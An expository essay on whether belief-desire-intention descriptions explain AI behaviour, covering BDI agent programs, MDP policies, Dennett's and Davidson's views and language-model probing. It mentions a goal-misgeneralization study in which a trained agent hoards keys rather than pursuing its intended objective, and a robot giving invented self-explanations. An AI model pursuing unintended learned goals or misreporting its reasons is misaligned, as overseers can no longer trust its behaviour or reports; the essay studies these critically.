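# Do beliefs, desires and intentions explain what AI systems do?

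## What the dispute is about

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) model describes an agent by what it takes to be true, what it wants and what it has committed itself to doing. Philosophers first developed these models to explain human planning, and programmers later used them to design software agents. People now apply the same three terms to systems that nobody designed around beliefs or desires, especially large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether describing these systems in such terms explains what they do or merely restates it.

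A figure in a computer maze moves one square at a time. It walks to a key, and an onlooker says that it wanted to open the door and believed the key was there. Unlike a report that the figure walked to the key, this explanation implies what it would have done in other circumstances. We should expect that it would have ignored the key if the door had been open, and that it would have gone to the key's old spot if someone had moved the key without the figure seeing. These expectations may be wrong.

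People judge remarks like this in an orderly way, and Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*. Just under 200 participants watched animations of a player searching boxes for the keys it needed to reach one of four gems. They rated sentences such as "The player believes that box 3 is empty." The researchers compared these ratings with those of a computer model that infers the player's goal and beliefs from its moves. The model assumes that the player has a goal and several guesses about where the keys are, some held more strongly than others. It also assumes that the player drops any guess that observation contradicts and favours moves that seem efficient given the remaining guesses. The model's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation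 fell to 0.10 when the researchers assumed instead that the player always knew where the keys were, and to 0.40 when they replaced planning with a simple tendency to move towards the gem.

So people share a structure for talking about beliefs, which includes planning and the possibility of false belief. But the result is evidence only about the people watching. The experimenters varied the figure's moves from maze to maze to prompt these judgements, and an animated figure has no inner workings that could hold a belief.

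### Belief, desire and intention

Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes, which are states directed at a content, such as that the door is locked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* distinguishes the two by "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to fit the world, so the belief that the door is locked is true if the door is locked and false if it isn't. The world is supposed to fit a desire, so the desire that the door be open is unsatisfied until the door is open.

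Neither a belief nor a desire leads to action alone. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a rule for how they combine, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. In plain words, if someone wants P, believes that P will not come about unless Q does, and believes they can bring about Q, then, other things being equal, they try to bring about Q. In the maze, P is the open door and Q is having the key. Without the belief that the door needs a key, the rule no longer predicts the walk, however strong the desire.

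An agent may want several things at once, and an intention is its commitment to pursue one of them. Some philosophers take intention to be a kind of desire, a kind of belief or a mixture of both. Others, including Michael Bratman, treat it as a distinct state, something like a plan that controls behaviour.

### Three kinds of system

BDI talk has three quite different subjects in AI, and an argument that works for one may fail for another.

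The easiest case is a program written with beliefs, desires and intentions as parts. *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (2022) describes one close to the opening case, in which grid-world actors, each with a favourite colour, must pick up the key of that colour and go to the matching door. Each actor stores beliefs about where the objects are, corrects them when an observation shows they are false, and at every step has one of three intentions: to find something, to go to it or to pick it up. "Belief" here is the name of a data structure, and a programmer can print out its contents.

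Other agents learn by trial and error. Training adjusts a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so that actions that lead to reward become more likely. Nobody writes a goal into the policy. In the "Keys and Chests" game of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the designers rewarded an agent for every chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. The reward was part of the training, so it doesn't establish what the trained agent wants, if it wants anything.

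Language models are the hardest subject. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes how they work. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and revises these lists through many layers, mixing in information from other tokens. It then assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Training on a vast amount of text sets the network's weights, the fixed numbers that govern these steps. Further training on sample conversations and on human rankings of answers turns the result into a chatbot.

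A language model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. If the model has anything like a belief about that text, its activations are the natural place to look. Researchers examine them in two ways, which Millière and Buckner illustrate with grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". To find out whether the activations contain the information that the subject is plural, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts "singular" or "plural" from the activations, and then test it on new sentences. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers intervene by removing the information about grammatical number from the activations, leaving the rest alone, and checking whether the verbs stop agreeing with their subjects.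 In experiments that Millière and Buckner cite, agreement got worse.

Plural subjects are very different from beliefs about doors, but the same two steps apply to a supposed belief. Even together, the steps are not enough. As Millière and Buckner point out, a representation must be capable of being wrong, and we can't say when an activation is wrong without some account of what it is for.

### Stances, states and strengths of claim

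The best-known defence of treating machines this way comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he asked how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. A player who takes the physical stance works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, which would succeed in principle but take far too long. A player who takes the design stance assumes that each part functions as designed and follows the program through. A player who takes the intentional stance treats the machine as rational, attributes goals and information to it, and asks which move would be best. Dennett thought the best chess programs of the day were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent's best hope of predicting a move was to look for the most rational one.

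For Dennett, the choice of stance is practical. A player takes the intentional stance and a repairman takes the physical one, and they do not contradict each other. The prediction was also the same whether one spoke of the computer's beliefs or its store of information. This leaves open what it takes to *have* a belief, and philosophers disagree about that.

Interpretationism is the view that to have beliefs and desires is to be well interpreted as having them on the basis of behaviour. In a leading version, found in Dennett's later work, a system is a believer if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires (the "intentional stance"), whatever goes on inside it.

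Representationalism is the view that having a belief or desire means having an inner state that represents what is believed or desired and helps cause behaviour. Fodor, who did the most to develop the view, held that this state is a sentence in an inner language, physically present in the head. On his account, whether the sentence is a belief or a desire depends on its role in the head's computations.

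Much of the dispute about machines arises because people use the same words for claims of different strength. The most modest claim is that it is convenient to describe machines in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. The computer scientist John McCarthy argued for this claim in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). Even someone with a program's complete listing often cannot observe its current state, he argued, and a simulation may run a billion times too slowly. A few words about the program's beliefs and goals may convey what that person does know.

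A stronger claim is that people who use BDI talk predict the system's behaviour better than people who don't. McCarthy (1996) set roughly this standard in *What has AI in Common with Philosophy?*, where he treated accounting for behaviour "to a sufficient degree" as reason enough to ascribe a mental quality.

The strongest claim is that BDI terms refer to causes, so that the agent's belief about the key is one of the things that made it walk. Predicting behavior in BDI terms does not establish this, because a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. McCarthy came close to the causal claim in his 1979 paper, where he defined a deliberate action as an output that would have been different if the machine's intentions had been different. But he added that judging such a conditional requires a theory that allows the intention to change while everything else stays fixed, and that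 the conditional may not be definitely true or false outside that theory.

### What an empty explanation looks like

In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a medical student why opium puts people to sleep. The student answers that opium has a "dormitive virtue", a power to make the senses drowsy, and the examiners applaud. Philosophers have since used the phrase to describe empty explanations.

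The flaw in the answer is less obvious than the joke suggests. Taylor's *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* sorts the complaints. If the dormitive virtue is just the fact that opium reliably induces sleep, the explanation is circular. If it is something further, it is mysterious, since the only evidence for it is the sleep it was meant to explain. Many critics also object that the answer leaves out the causal detail. A better answer is that opium contains alkaloids such as morphine, which bind to receptors in the brain. From this, a pharmacologist can predict that a drug that blocks those receptors should weaken the effect.

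Taylor sees some value in the student's answer, because it directs attention to the opium and away from the sleepers and their surroundings. On Taylor's account, anyone explaining an effect has to report something it depends on, and the kind of dependence has to suit the occasion. The student is at a medical examination, which calls for a mechanism.

"It walked to the key because it had a key-approaching tendency" is circular in the same way as the student's answer about dormitive virtue. The onlooker's remark about the door is open to the same complaint if the only evidence for the desire and the belief is the walk itself. The remark looks better because neither the desire (an open door) nor the belief (a key in that place) refers to walking, but in that case the extra vocabulary merely hides the circularity.

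### Four tests

Four tests separate a BDI explanation worth having from a dormitive virtue.

1. Independence: one can identify the belief, desire or intention without relying on the very act it is meant to explain.
2. Prediction: the attribution predicts behaviour better than a rival description does.
3. Transfer: the attribution goes on predicting in situations unlike the ones that prompted it.
4. Intervention: changing the supposed state changes behaviour in the way the attribution predicts.

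Behaviour alone can sometimes provide independent evidence for a belief or desire, without any examination of the system's internals. In an experiment in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), a player picks up a red key, and observers conclude that it is after the circular gem, the only one that requires a red key. The player also needs a blue key. When it later walks straight past box 1, they conclude that it does not believe there is a blue key inside. The observers infer the goal from one act and use it to help interpret another. This support is only partial, because each attribution still depends on others. Dennett conceded that ascriptions of belief and desire are circular in this way, but held that they are constrained by a creature's needs, the regularities in its behaviour and the assumption that it is well designed.

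How hard the prediction test is depends on the rival explanation used for comparison. For the figure in the maze, a fair rival might be the habit "go to the nearest key", which accounts for the walk just as well without assuming anything about the door. For a program, the rival explanation may be its own code.

Keys and Chests shows why transfer needs to be tested separately. In training, the game had twice as many chests as keys, and "it wants to open chests" would have been a natural description of the agent. When the experimenters reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were of no use to it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* redescribes its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*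 (2025) uses a later version of the game. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values only chests and one that also values keys for their own sake should behave in nearly the same way, but with 10 keys and 3 chests they mostly behave differently, because the agent that values keys makes long detours to collect them. Checking an attribution only in levels with few keys and many chests therefore does little to test it.

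Intervening on a belief is simple when a programmer wrote it into the system, because a researcher can edit the stored position of the key and watch where the actor goes. In a language model, researchers must first find activations that might carry the belief, so they usually probe before they intervene.

How many of the tests an attribution must pass depends on what one thinks a belief is. Fodor required that beliefs and desires have content that can be true or satisfied, that they have causal powers, and that the everyday generalizations about them be largely true. A representationalist of this kind needs an attribution to pass all four tests, especially the intervention test, because an inner state that makes no difference to behaviour cannot be the belief or desire that explains it. An interpretationist needs it to pass the prediction and transfer tests, and can use other behaviour instead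 of inner states to meet the independence test. Interpretationists don't have to intervene inside the machine; it would be enough to let the agent see that the key is gone and check whether it turns back.

Eliminativists, who hold that beliefs and desires as ordinarily understood do not exist, can accept the tests and expect BDI explanations to fail them. Paul Churchland, their best-known advocate, expected a completed neuroscience to explain what people do better than beliefs and desires can. Philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Anscombe would reject the intervention test because they think a reason makes sense of an act without causing it.

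## Programs built from beliefs, desires and intentions

Some programs have beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI) in a plain sense, because a programmer gave each kind of state a place in memory. The best known is the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which dates from the 1980s and has helped engineers diagnose faults on the space shuttle. AgentSpeak, a later and simpler language, influenced several of the BDI languages that researchers use today. If BDI explanations work anywhere in AI, they should work for these programs, because anyone can check an explanation by looking in the program for the states in question.

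### The control cycle

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, used the working conditions of an air-traffic system to argue for the three components. Such a system senses only a little of its surroundings at a time, for example the wind at a few aircraft, so it needs a stored record of the rest, which they called its beliefs. It also needs information about its objectives, which may conflict, and they called these its desires (programmers usually say "goals"). The weather may change while the system is still computing, and choosing again at every moment would take too long, so the system stores the course of action it has already chosen, which is its intention.

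The programmer also writes a library of plans in advance. Each plan has a trigger, the event that makes the plan worth considering, and a condition, what the program must believe before it can use the plan. The rest of the plan is a list of steps. A step may be an action or a further goal, and if it is a goal, the program has to find another plan to achieve it.

The program then repeats a cycle. Details differ between languages, but it goes roughly like this:

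1. Read the sensors and any messages, and update the beliefs.
2. Find the plans whose triggers match what has just happened, and discard those whose conditions the beliefs do not satisfy.
3. Select one of the remaining plans.
4. Put it on the intention stack, a pile of unfinished plans in which each plan serves the one beneath it.
5. Execute one step of the plan on top.
6. Drop goals and plans that have succeeded or become impossible, and keep the others.

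The programmer decides how firmly the program sticks to a plan. Cohen and Levesque wrote one of the first logics of intention, and they made commitment to a plan part of their definition of intention.

### A delivery robot in five cycles

Suppose a mail-room robot has a parcel on board and believes that the east and west corridors are both clear. Its library has three plans. "Deliver" responds to a request to take a parcel to Room 12 and requires that the parcel be on board. It has two steps: be at Room 12, then release the parcel. "East route" responds to the goal of being at Room 12 and requires a belief that the east corridor is clear. Its steps are to drive to the corridor and then along it. "West route" responds to the same goal, requires a belief that the west corridor is clear, and has one step, to drive round that way.

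| Cycle | New information | Plan selected | Step executed | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request to deliver the parcel | Deliver | Set the goal of being at Room 12 | Deliver |
| 2 | New goal: be at Room 12 | East route | Drive to the east corridor | East route, on top of Deliver |
| 3 | A pallet blocks the east corridor | None | None; drop East route and set the goal again | Deliver |
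| 4 | The goal of being at Room 12, again | West route | Drive round by the west corridor | Deliver |
| 5 | Position sensor reads Room 12 | None | Release the parcel | Empty |

In the third cycle, the program replaces the entry "east corridor clear" with "east corridor blocked". East route can no longer work, so the program removes it from the stack. Deliver is still underneath with its first step unfinished, so the program looks for another way to reach Room 12.

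If the program keeps a log of these changes, it can answer someone who asks why the robot went west:

> The robot took the west corridor because it had the goal of reaching Room 12 and believed that the west corridor was clear and the east corridor blocked. It had that goal because it intended to deliver the parcel. It intended to deliver the parcel because it had received a request and believed the parcel was on board.

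Every clause corresponds to a timestamped entry in the robot's log. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) lists eighteen questions that a record of an agent's mental states should answer, including which beliefs motivated a desire, which desire an intention fulfils, and when each state began and ended. The log answers most of these well, but it doesn't adequately explain why the robot tried the east corridor first, which a user might easily ask. Both routes were usable in the second cycle. If the program takes the first usable plan in the library, the robot tried the east corridor first because the programmer typed East route above West route, not because of any belief or desire the robot had.

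Otherwise the explanation passes the tests for a BDI explanation fairly easily. An engineer can read the belief about the corridor before the robot moves, so the evidence for the belief is independent of the act. The engineer can also change what the robot does by editing its beliefs and goals. If they change the entry for the east corridor to "blocked" while the robot is still in the mail room, it will set off west at once, even if the real corridor is empty. If they change the goal to Room 14, it will look for plans that lead there. The strictest rival predictor is the program's own code, which predicts at least as well, but stepping through the code shows that it compares the same entries that the explanation mentions.

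The labels do not account for this success. If no plan uses an entry in the belief store, such as "the lobby lights are on", changing that entry will not change what the robot does. Not every system that engineers describe in BDI terms has entries labeled this way. Rao and Georgeff said that one could specify a system in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions without building a separate data structure for each. They said they chose separate structures because these make a system easier to build, check and talk to. In their practical version, an intention is an ordinary program stack that holds plans.

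### McDermott's objection to names

The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised labels of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), calling them "wishful mnemonics". His examples were UNDERSTAND and GOAL. A programmer who gives part of a program one of these names may come to think that the program understands something, though they have only chosen a name. In a passage that appears in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), McDermott recommended naming the part G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still persuade anyone that it did any understanding.

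"Belief" was not on his list, but the test applies to it too. We can rename the robot's belief store G0034, its goals G0035 and its intention stack G0036. The robot still delivers the parcel, and the log now records that it went west because G0035 contained "at Room 12" and G0034 contained "east corridor blocked".

A patient reader could still work out much of what the renamed program does. When G0034 doesn't match the sensor readings, the program changes G0034. When G0034 doesn't match G0035, the program leaves G0035 alone and moves the robot until they match. Philosophers use this difference, called direction of fit, to distinguish beliefs from desires. The reader could also see that G0036 keeps the robot on one route until something goes wrong. The way the program uses these structures is therefore a reason to call them beliefs, desires and intentions, even without the original names.

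If we rename the contents too, so that "east corridor blocked" becomes "q7", nothing in the program shows that q7 concerns a corridor. The same code, connected to other sensors and motors, might sort fruit. To find out what q7 means, the reader would have to look at the robot in its building and notice that q7 appears when a sensor detects something in the way.

The people who built BDI systems conceded part of McDermott's point. In Georgeff, Pell and colleagues' *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, a set of panel responses, Georgeff wrote that in computational terms a belief is only a stored record of how things stand, possibly the value of a single variable, and that a goal may be the value of a variable too. But he argued that storing goals is useful. Conventional software runs each task with no record of why, so it cannot recover from a failure unless the programmer foresaw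 that failure. A person who misses a train can find another way because they remember where they were going. Whatever its variables are called, a delivery robot that stores its goal can likewise look for another way to deliver the parcel, while one with a fixed script (drive east, drive along the corridor, release the parcel) would stop at the pallet or release the parcel in front of it.

This is a good reply to the charge that the structures do nothing, but a weaker one to the complaint about the word "belief". If any variable that tracks the world is a belief, then a lift controller has beliefs about which floor it is on, and the word no longer distinguishes BDI programs from others. Logan, who works in the field, made a related concession in *An Agent Programming Manifesto*. He described the basic problem as choosing suitable goals and means together as circumstances change, and held that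 this problem does not depend on being described in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Engineers seem to agree, since a 2014 survey he cites found that only 10% of mature agent applications clearly used a BDI platform, although information was missing for some of them.

There is some evidence that the vocabulary helps programmers. Rao and Georgeff reported that when plans replaced FORTRAN rules in a simulation of air combat, the time needed to change the pilots' tactics fell from two months to less than a day. But the new system also had modular plans and an interpreter to manage them, so the vocabulary may have contributed little to the gain. Philip Agre, quoted in *wishful mnemonics*, observed that a new technical method tends to come with a new way of talking, and that any worthwhile system needs several methods working together. That makes it hard to tell which of them caused an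 improvement.

The words can also mislead. Bridewell (2022) argued in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously* that BDI terms are much thinner than the everyday terms they resemble. If we know that a colleague intends to bake bread, we expect them to notice a sale on flour, but a BDI program with the same intention may not. Similarly, we would expect a human courier who believed that a pallet was blocking the corridor to warn the next courier, or to mention it when asked for directions. The robot will do neither, because its only three plans are for delivering parcels. Its belief explains the detour, but anyone who expects it to do everything a person with that belief would do will often be wrong. Of the four tests, transfer is where the English word is most misleading.

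### Logics that no program runs

McDermott's complaint was about names in programs, but Michael Wooldridge raised a separate difficulty about the logics researchers use to describe those programs. In *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency* (2000), he called a theory of agency computationally grounded if we can interpret it in terms of a concrete computational model. Without such an interpretation, he argued, we cannot claim that the theory expresses properties of real systems.

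Rao and Georgeff's logic shows why one might worry. It defines belief using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. They showed how to obtain these worlds from a decision tree, a diagram of an agent's choices and the chance events that may intervene. For the delivery robot, the tree might contain one chance event, whether the east corridor is blocked, and one choice, which way to go. Removing the chance event and copying the tree once for each outcome leaves two trees, one with the corridor blocked and one with it clear. Each tree is a possible world that still contains both routes.

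The robot believes a statement if it is true in all the worlds that its beliefs leave open. The paths through each world that have some payoff, such as those that end at Room 12, can represent its desires, and the best of those paths represent its intentions. The logic then drops the probabilities and payoffs, so the robot either believes a statement or does not.

This gives the robot beliefs that are not stored in its memory. Suppose that in every world the robot considers possible, a fire door is shut whenever the east corridor is blocked. According to the logic, a robot that believes the corridor is blocked also believes that the fire door is shut. But the practical version of PRS that Rao and Georgeff described stores only simple facts about the present, with no "if" and no "or". Unless a sensor or a programmer adds the fact that the door is shut, the robot can't use a plan that requires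 it to be shut. Someone predicting the robot's behaviour from the logic would wrongly expect that plan to be available.

Rao and Georgeff knew that the logic was an idealisation. They said that a program faithful to it would need proofs that no procedure can compute, so they simplified it. They still claimed a link between the program and the logic, describing the stack of plans as an efficient way of capturing the paths in the intention worlds, which the program generates only as it needs them. They used the logic mainly to specify how an agent should behave and to check that it does. A specification can do that without resembling anything inside the machine.

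In *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents*, Alechina and Logan preferred to change the logic. They argued for "syntactic" logics, which treat a belief as a formula. We can then say that the robot believes what it has stored or derived, so it has no belief about the fire door until it has drawn the inference. This approach gives up the elegance of possible worlds but fits the program much more closely. Wooldridge's requirement therefore counts against explaining the robot's detour by its possible worlds, but not against explaining it from the log, because every term in that explanation already refers to a stored entry.

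### Would a policy do the same job?

Even if the log is accurate, we might be able to explain the robot without it. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a problem by the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action in each state. Solving the MDP produces a policy that gives the best action in every state. A robot that follows such a policy finds its current state in the policy and takes the action given for that state, without ever looking up an intention.

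Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, worked out how the two descriptions relate. Both use the same states, actions and transitions. The robot's beliefs serve the same purpose as the MDP's record of the current state. Simari and Parsons set aside rewards, because they matter only in determining the policy, and desires, because they matter only in leading to intentions. That leaves the relationship between policies and intentions to work out.

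They defined an intention as a state the agent is committed to bringing about, and an "i-plan" as a sequence of actions for reaching it. An i-plan obeys a policy if, in every state along its planned route, it prescribes the same action as the policy. One way they gave to value an i-plan is to add the reward for the first action, half the reward for the second, a third of the reward for the third, and so on. If delivery is worth 10 and nothing else earns a reward, a route that delivers on the fourth action is worth 2.5 and one that delivers on the fifth is worth 2.

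Under these definitions, they proved that a BDI agent's i-plans obey an optimal policy if the agent always selects the best intention and the best i-plan for it, and breaks ties the same way the policy does. The simplest proof assumes that actions always have their expected effects and that the agent knows which state it is in. They then extended the result to actions with uncertain effects and to agents that have only probabilities for which state they are in.

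A policy can also be converted into an intention, and i-plans into a policy, without assuming that anything is optimal. To get an intention from a policy, one follows the policy from the current state, assuming that each action has its most likely result, and stops at the first state that is better than its neighbours. That state is the intention, and the actions leading to it are the i-plan. A policy built from i-plans prescribes each plan's action in the states along its route and no action in all other states. Simari and Parsons admitted that this policy is not very good.

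If a mechanical procedure can extract an intention from any policy, then we seem to have as much reason to attribute intentions to an agent that contains only a policy as to one with a stack of plans. This seems to count against the idea that intentions explain anything.

But the equivalence with an optimal policy depends on an assumption that real BDI programs rarely meet. They usually choose a goal first and then work out how to achieve it. For example, the robot might have to choose between delivering a parcel worth 10 to a distant room, which takes twenty actions, and delivering one worth 8 to the room next door, which takes two. By the formula above, the first option is worth 0.5 and the second 4. A program that picks the more valuable parcel before counting the steps will set off for the distant room. Explaining this mistake requires mentioning the order in which the program makes its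 choices, which the optimal policy does not include.

We could instead write down a policy that copies whatever the robot does, mistakes included, but it would have to cover more than the state of the building. Two robots may stand in the same spot, with the same corridors clear, and drive in different directions because one has the goal of reaching Room 12 and the other Room 14. A policy that gives one action for each state can describe both robots only if "state" includes the contents of the robot's memory, and then the description still includes the beliefs and the stack.

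In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, Simari and Parsons compared the two approaches on different sizes of a simplified Tileworld, a grid in which an agent scores points by moving to holes that appear and disappear. The agent can be on any square, and each square may or may not contain a hole, so an n × n grid has n² × 2^(n²) states. A 4 × 4 grid has about a million, a 5 × 5 grid about 839 million and a 10 × 10 grid about 10^32. Simari and Parsons put the practical limit for an exact solution at 4 × 4 or 5 × 5. For larger grids they used approximations, such as letting the agent consider only the nearest few holes. The approximate policies beat the BDI agent on a 7 × 7 grid, but the BDI agent did better on a 20 × 20 grid.

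That result shows that an agent can save computation by storing an intention instead of working out what to do in every state. It does not show that large problems require intentions, because it depends on the approximations that Simari and Parsons tried. Trained neural networks now represent policies for far larger problems without listing the states. *On Partially Observable MDPs and BDI Models* makes a more modest case for the vocabulary. It argues that BDI terms give designers a more intuitive way to specify MDPs in which the agent cannot be sure of the current state. On this view, the terms are useful to the designer regardless of how the solver handles the problem.

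So we could explain what the delivery robot does without the words "belief", "desire" and "intention", as McDermott's test already suggested. But we would still need to distinguish its record of the corridors, its destination and its current route, because changing each one has a different effect on what the robot does next.

### Explanations that people accept

Bridewell cites work by Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle, who found that people naturally use mental states to explain what robots do. De Graaf and Malle argued that an AI system should explain itself in the same terms if people are to trust it to the right degree.

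Several researchers have generated such explanations from BDI programs and asked people about them. In 2010 Joost Broekens, Maaike Harbers and colleagues had 30 people rate how useful and how natural they found three kinds of automatically generated explanation. The ratings depended on the action being explained, so no single rule, such as always citing the goal, suited every case. Michael Winikoff and colleagues later added "valuings", or preferences for one option over another, to beliefs and desires. Something similar could help the delivery robot explain itself, since its beliefs and goal do not explain why it chose the east corridor over the west. It could cite a preference for shorter routes if its program stored one. Otherwise "I prefer the shorter route" would be false, though the user might like it more than the true explanation, which is the order of the robot's plans.

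Ratings cannot distinguish between those two cases, because users may find a true explanation from the log tedious and an invented one natural. To find out whether an explanation is true, we have to check whether the entry was in the program, whether the program read it, and whether the robot would have acted differently without it.

A language model can easily describe the same behaviour with or without mentioning beliefs and intentions. In *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots*, Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026) built a simulated wheeled robot that uses a small language model to describe its behaviour in three ways: by its beliefs and intentions, by the purpose of its movements, or by low-level operations. They want to hold the behaviour fixed, vary only the wording and see how readily people attribute mental states to the robot.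 The paper has no results from human participants yet, only sample dialogues from a simulated bookshop and a small house.

The dialogues still help in judging whether what the robot says about itself is true. When it gives its position and adds that it is 95% confident "based on my odometry", it may well be reporting stored information, because each of its beliefs has a confidence value and a source. In the house, a user tells the robot that it looks dirty and should go to the sink, and it replies that it is "in need of a quick wash". None of its six categories of belief (identity, capability, position, locations, navigation and the user's intent) covers dirt.

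The mechanical wording is no more reliable. On its way to a bookshelf, the robot reports a velocity command with the values −1.56 and −1.59. Those are the shelf's coordinates on the map, so the language model apparently copied the destination into a sentence about speed. A reader wary of talk about beliefs might well have trusted that sentence the most. Pisaneschi and colleagues log the robot's beliefs, desires, intention and action at each event, so they could check every such sentence against the log before asking anyone whether it sounds convincing.

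## The charge that belief and desire talk only redescribes behaviour

The delivery robot's log lists its goal and beliefs before it moves, so nobody has to infer them from its route. Trained systems keep no such log, so someone who says that a trained agent wanted the key usually has only its behaviour to go on. Critics object that the remark just redescribes that behaviour. Some argue that such explanations are circular, and others that reasons are the wrong kind of thing to be causes. A more recent objection is that a suitable choice of goal can make anything, even a stone, look rational.

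### The strongest desire

The blog post *Dimensions of Desire* (2008) argues that a claim many people find obvious, that we always act on our strongest desire given what we believe, is either trivial or false. If the strongest desire is defined as the one a person acts on, the claim is true, but we can't tell what someone most desires until they act, and then the desire can't explain the act. If the strongest desire is the one a person feels most keenly, the claim is false, because people sometimes resist what tempts them most. If it is the desire for the end they think best on reflection, the claim is also false, because people sometimes give in to temptation.

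A commenter on the post replied that physics has principles like this too. A body's acceleration depends on the sum of the forces acting on it. When the known forces do not explain an acceleration, physicists look for something further, which is how they came to propose dark matter. But physicists also have laws for particular forces. They can calculate the gravitational force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them, before either body moves. "People act on their strongest desire" gives us no way to work out the strength of any desire in advance.

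The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that desires do more than redescribe behaviour because they show in more than one way. In a 1963 paper that opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), he compared them with solubility. To call a sugar lump soluble is to say that it will dissolve in water, so its solubility explains its dissolving only in a rather trivial way. A crystal structure that experiments had linked to dissolving would explain much more. But solubility has a single test, whereas a desire also shows in a person's feelings and in actions other than the one we want to explain. People also generally know what they want without looking for evidence.

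Only part of this reply carries over to machines. We have no good reason to think that a maze agent feels anything, and it can't tell us what it wants, so the only evidence left is its other actions. If it chooses a gem over a key in one maze and does the same in another, a lasting preference for gems explains the second choice without circularity. But if its choice flips whenever the floor changes colour, we would need a new strongest desire for each colour, and "desire" would again be a name for whatever the agent did.

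### Whether a reason can be a cause

A. I. Melden based a different objection on the claim that a cause must be "logically distinct" from its effect. We can describe a spark without mentioning the fire it starts, but we can't say what it is to want to turn on the light without mentioning turning on the light. Melden and several other philosophers of the time concluded that reasons do not cause actions. On their view, giving a reason explains an action by making clear what the action was. When we learn that a driver raised his arm to signal a turn, the movement makes sense because we see it as signalling.

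Davidson agreed that giving a reason redescribes the action, but he replied that we often redescribe events by their causes. When we call an injury a burn, we redescribe it and also say what caused it. Logical connections hold between descriptions of events, so one event can cause another even when their descriptions are logically connected. If A caused B, then "the cause of B caused B" is true by logic alone, but A still caused B. The logical connection in Melden's case is also weaker than it looks, since someone can want to turn on the light and never do it.

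Davidson's argument that reasons are causes begins with the difference between having a reason and acting because of it. Suppose a driver is approaching a turn, knows that he ought to signal, knows how to do it, and raises his arm. All of this could be true even if he was only waving to a friend. In that case he had a reason to signal, but it was not why he raised his arm. Davidson held that we need the notion of a cause to account for this "because". On his analysis, a person's main reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. The person acts for that reason only if the attitude and belief together cause the action. Davidson did not think that these conditions were sufficient, and he defended the causal view partly by arguing that nobody had offered a satisfactory alternative.

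The same distinction applies to the delivery robot. Suppose it drives west with two goals in memory, to take a parcel to Room 12 and to recharge at a socket in the west corridor. Either goal would make sense of the route. An engineer can delete each goal in turn and run the robot again. If it still goes west without the charging goal but stays put without the delivery goal, it went west to deliver the parcel. "It was going to recharge" would then be an intelligible redescription of the trip, but it would be false.

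Some of Davidson's opponents also argued that causes fall under laws and reasons do not. For example, one person hands over their wallet when threatened and another refuses. Davidson accepted that no precise law connects reasons with actions, because what we later call *the* reason was one consideration among many at the time. But he thought a causal claim could be true without a law stated in the same terms. We can see that a rock broke a window without knowing a law that predicts which blows break which windows. The law that covers a person's action might be stated only in terms of neurons or chemistry. If he was right, a belief and a desire could cause an action that nobody could have predicted from them, so an attribution could pass the intervention test and still predict behaviour poorly.

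*Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Davidson with overturning the consensus of his day, so that people now often regard the causal view as obviously true. His argument answers an objection to saying that an AI system's beliefs and desires cause what it does, but it is not evidence that any particular system has them.

### A utility function for anything

The triviality charge starts from the formal way of describing what an agent wants. A utility function gives each option a number, and a rational agent picks the option with the highest number. Take any policy that prescribes one action in each situation. Write π(s) for the action it prescribes in situation s, and define the utility of taking an action a in that situation as follows:

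u(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

The policy now gets the highest possible utility whatever it does. This works for a thermostat set to 20°C, and for a stone if we count lying still and falling as its actions.

| Situation | Utility 1 | Utility 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stone on a table | Lie still | Fall |
| Stone with nothing under it | Fall | Lie still |
| Thermostat, room at 18°C | Turn the heat on | Anything else |
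| Thermostat, room at 20°C | Leave the heat as it is | Anything else |
| Thermostat, room at 22°C | Turn the heat off | Anything else |

If someone wires the thermostat backwards, so that it heats a hot room and leaves a cold one unheated, we can swap two entries in its utility table and it is as rational as before. We therefore can't use a utility function like this to tell a working thermostat from a broken one. We also have to know what the object does before we can fill in the table, and we can't use the table to predict what it will do in any situation we left out.

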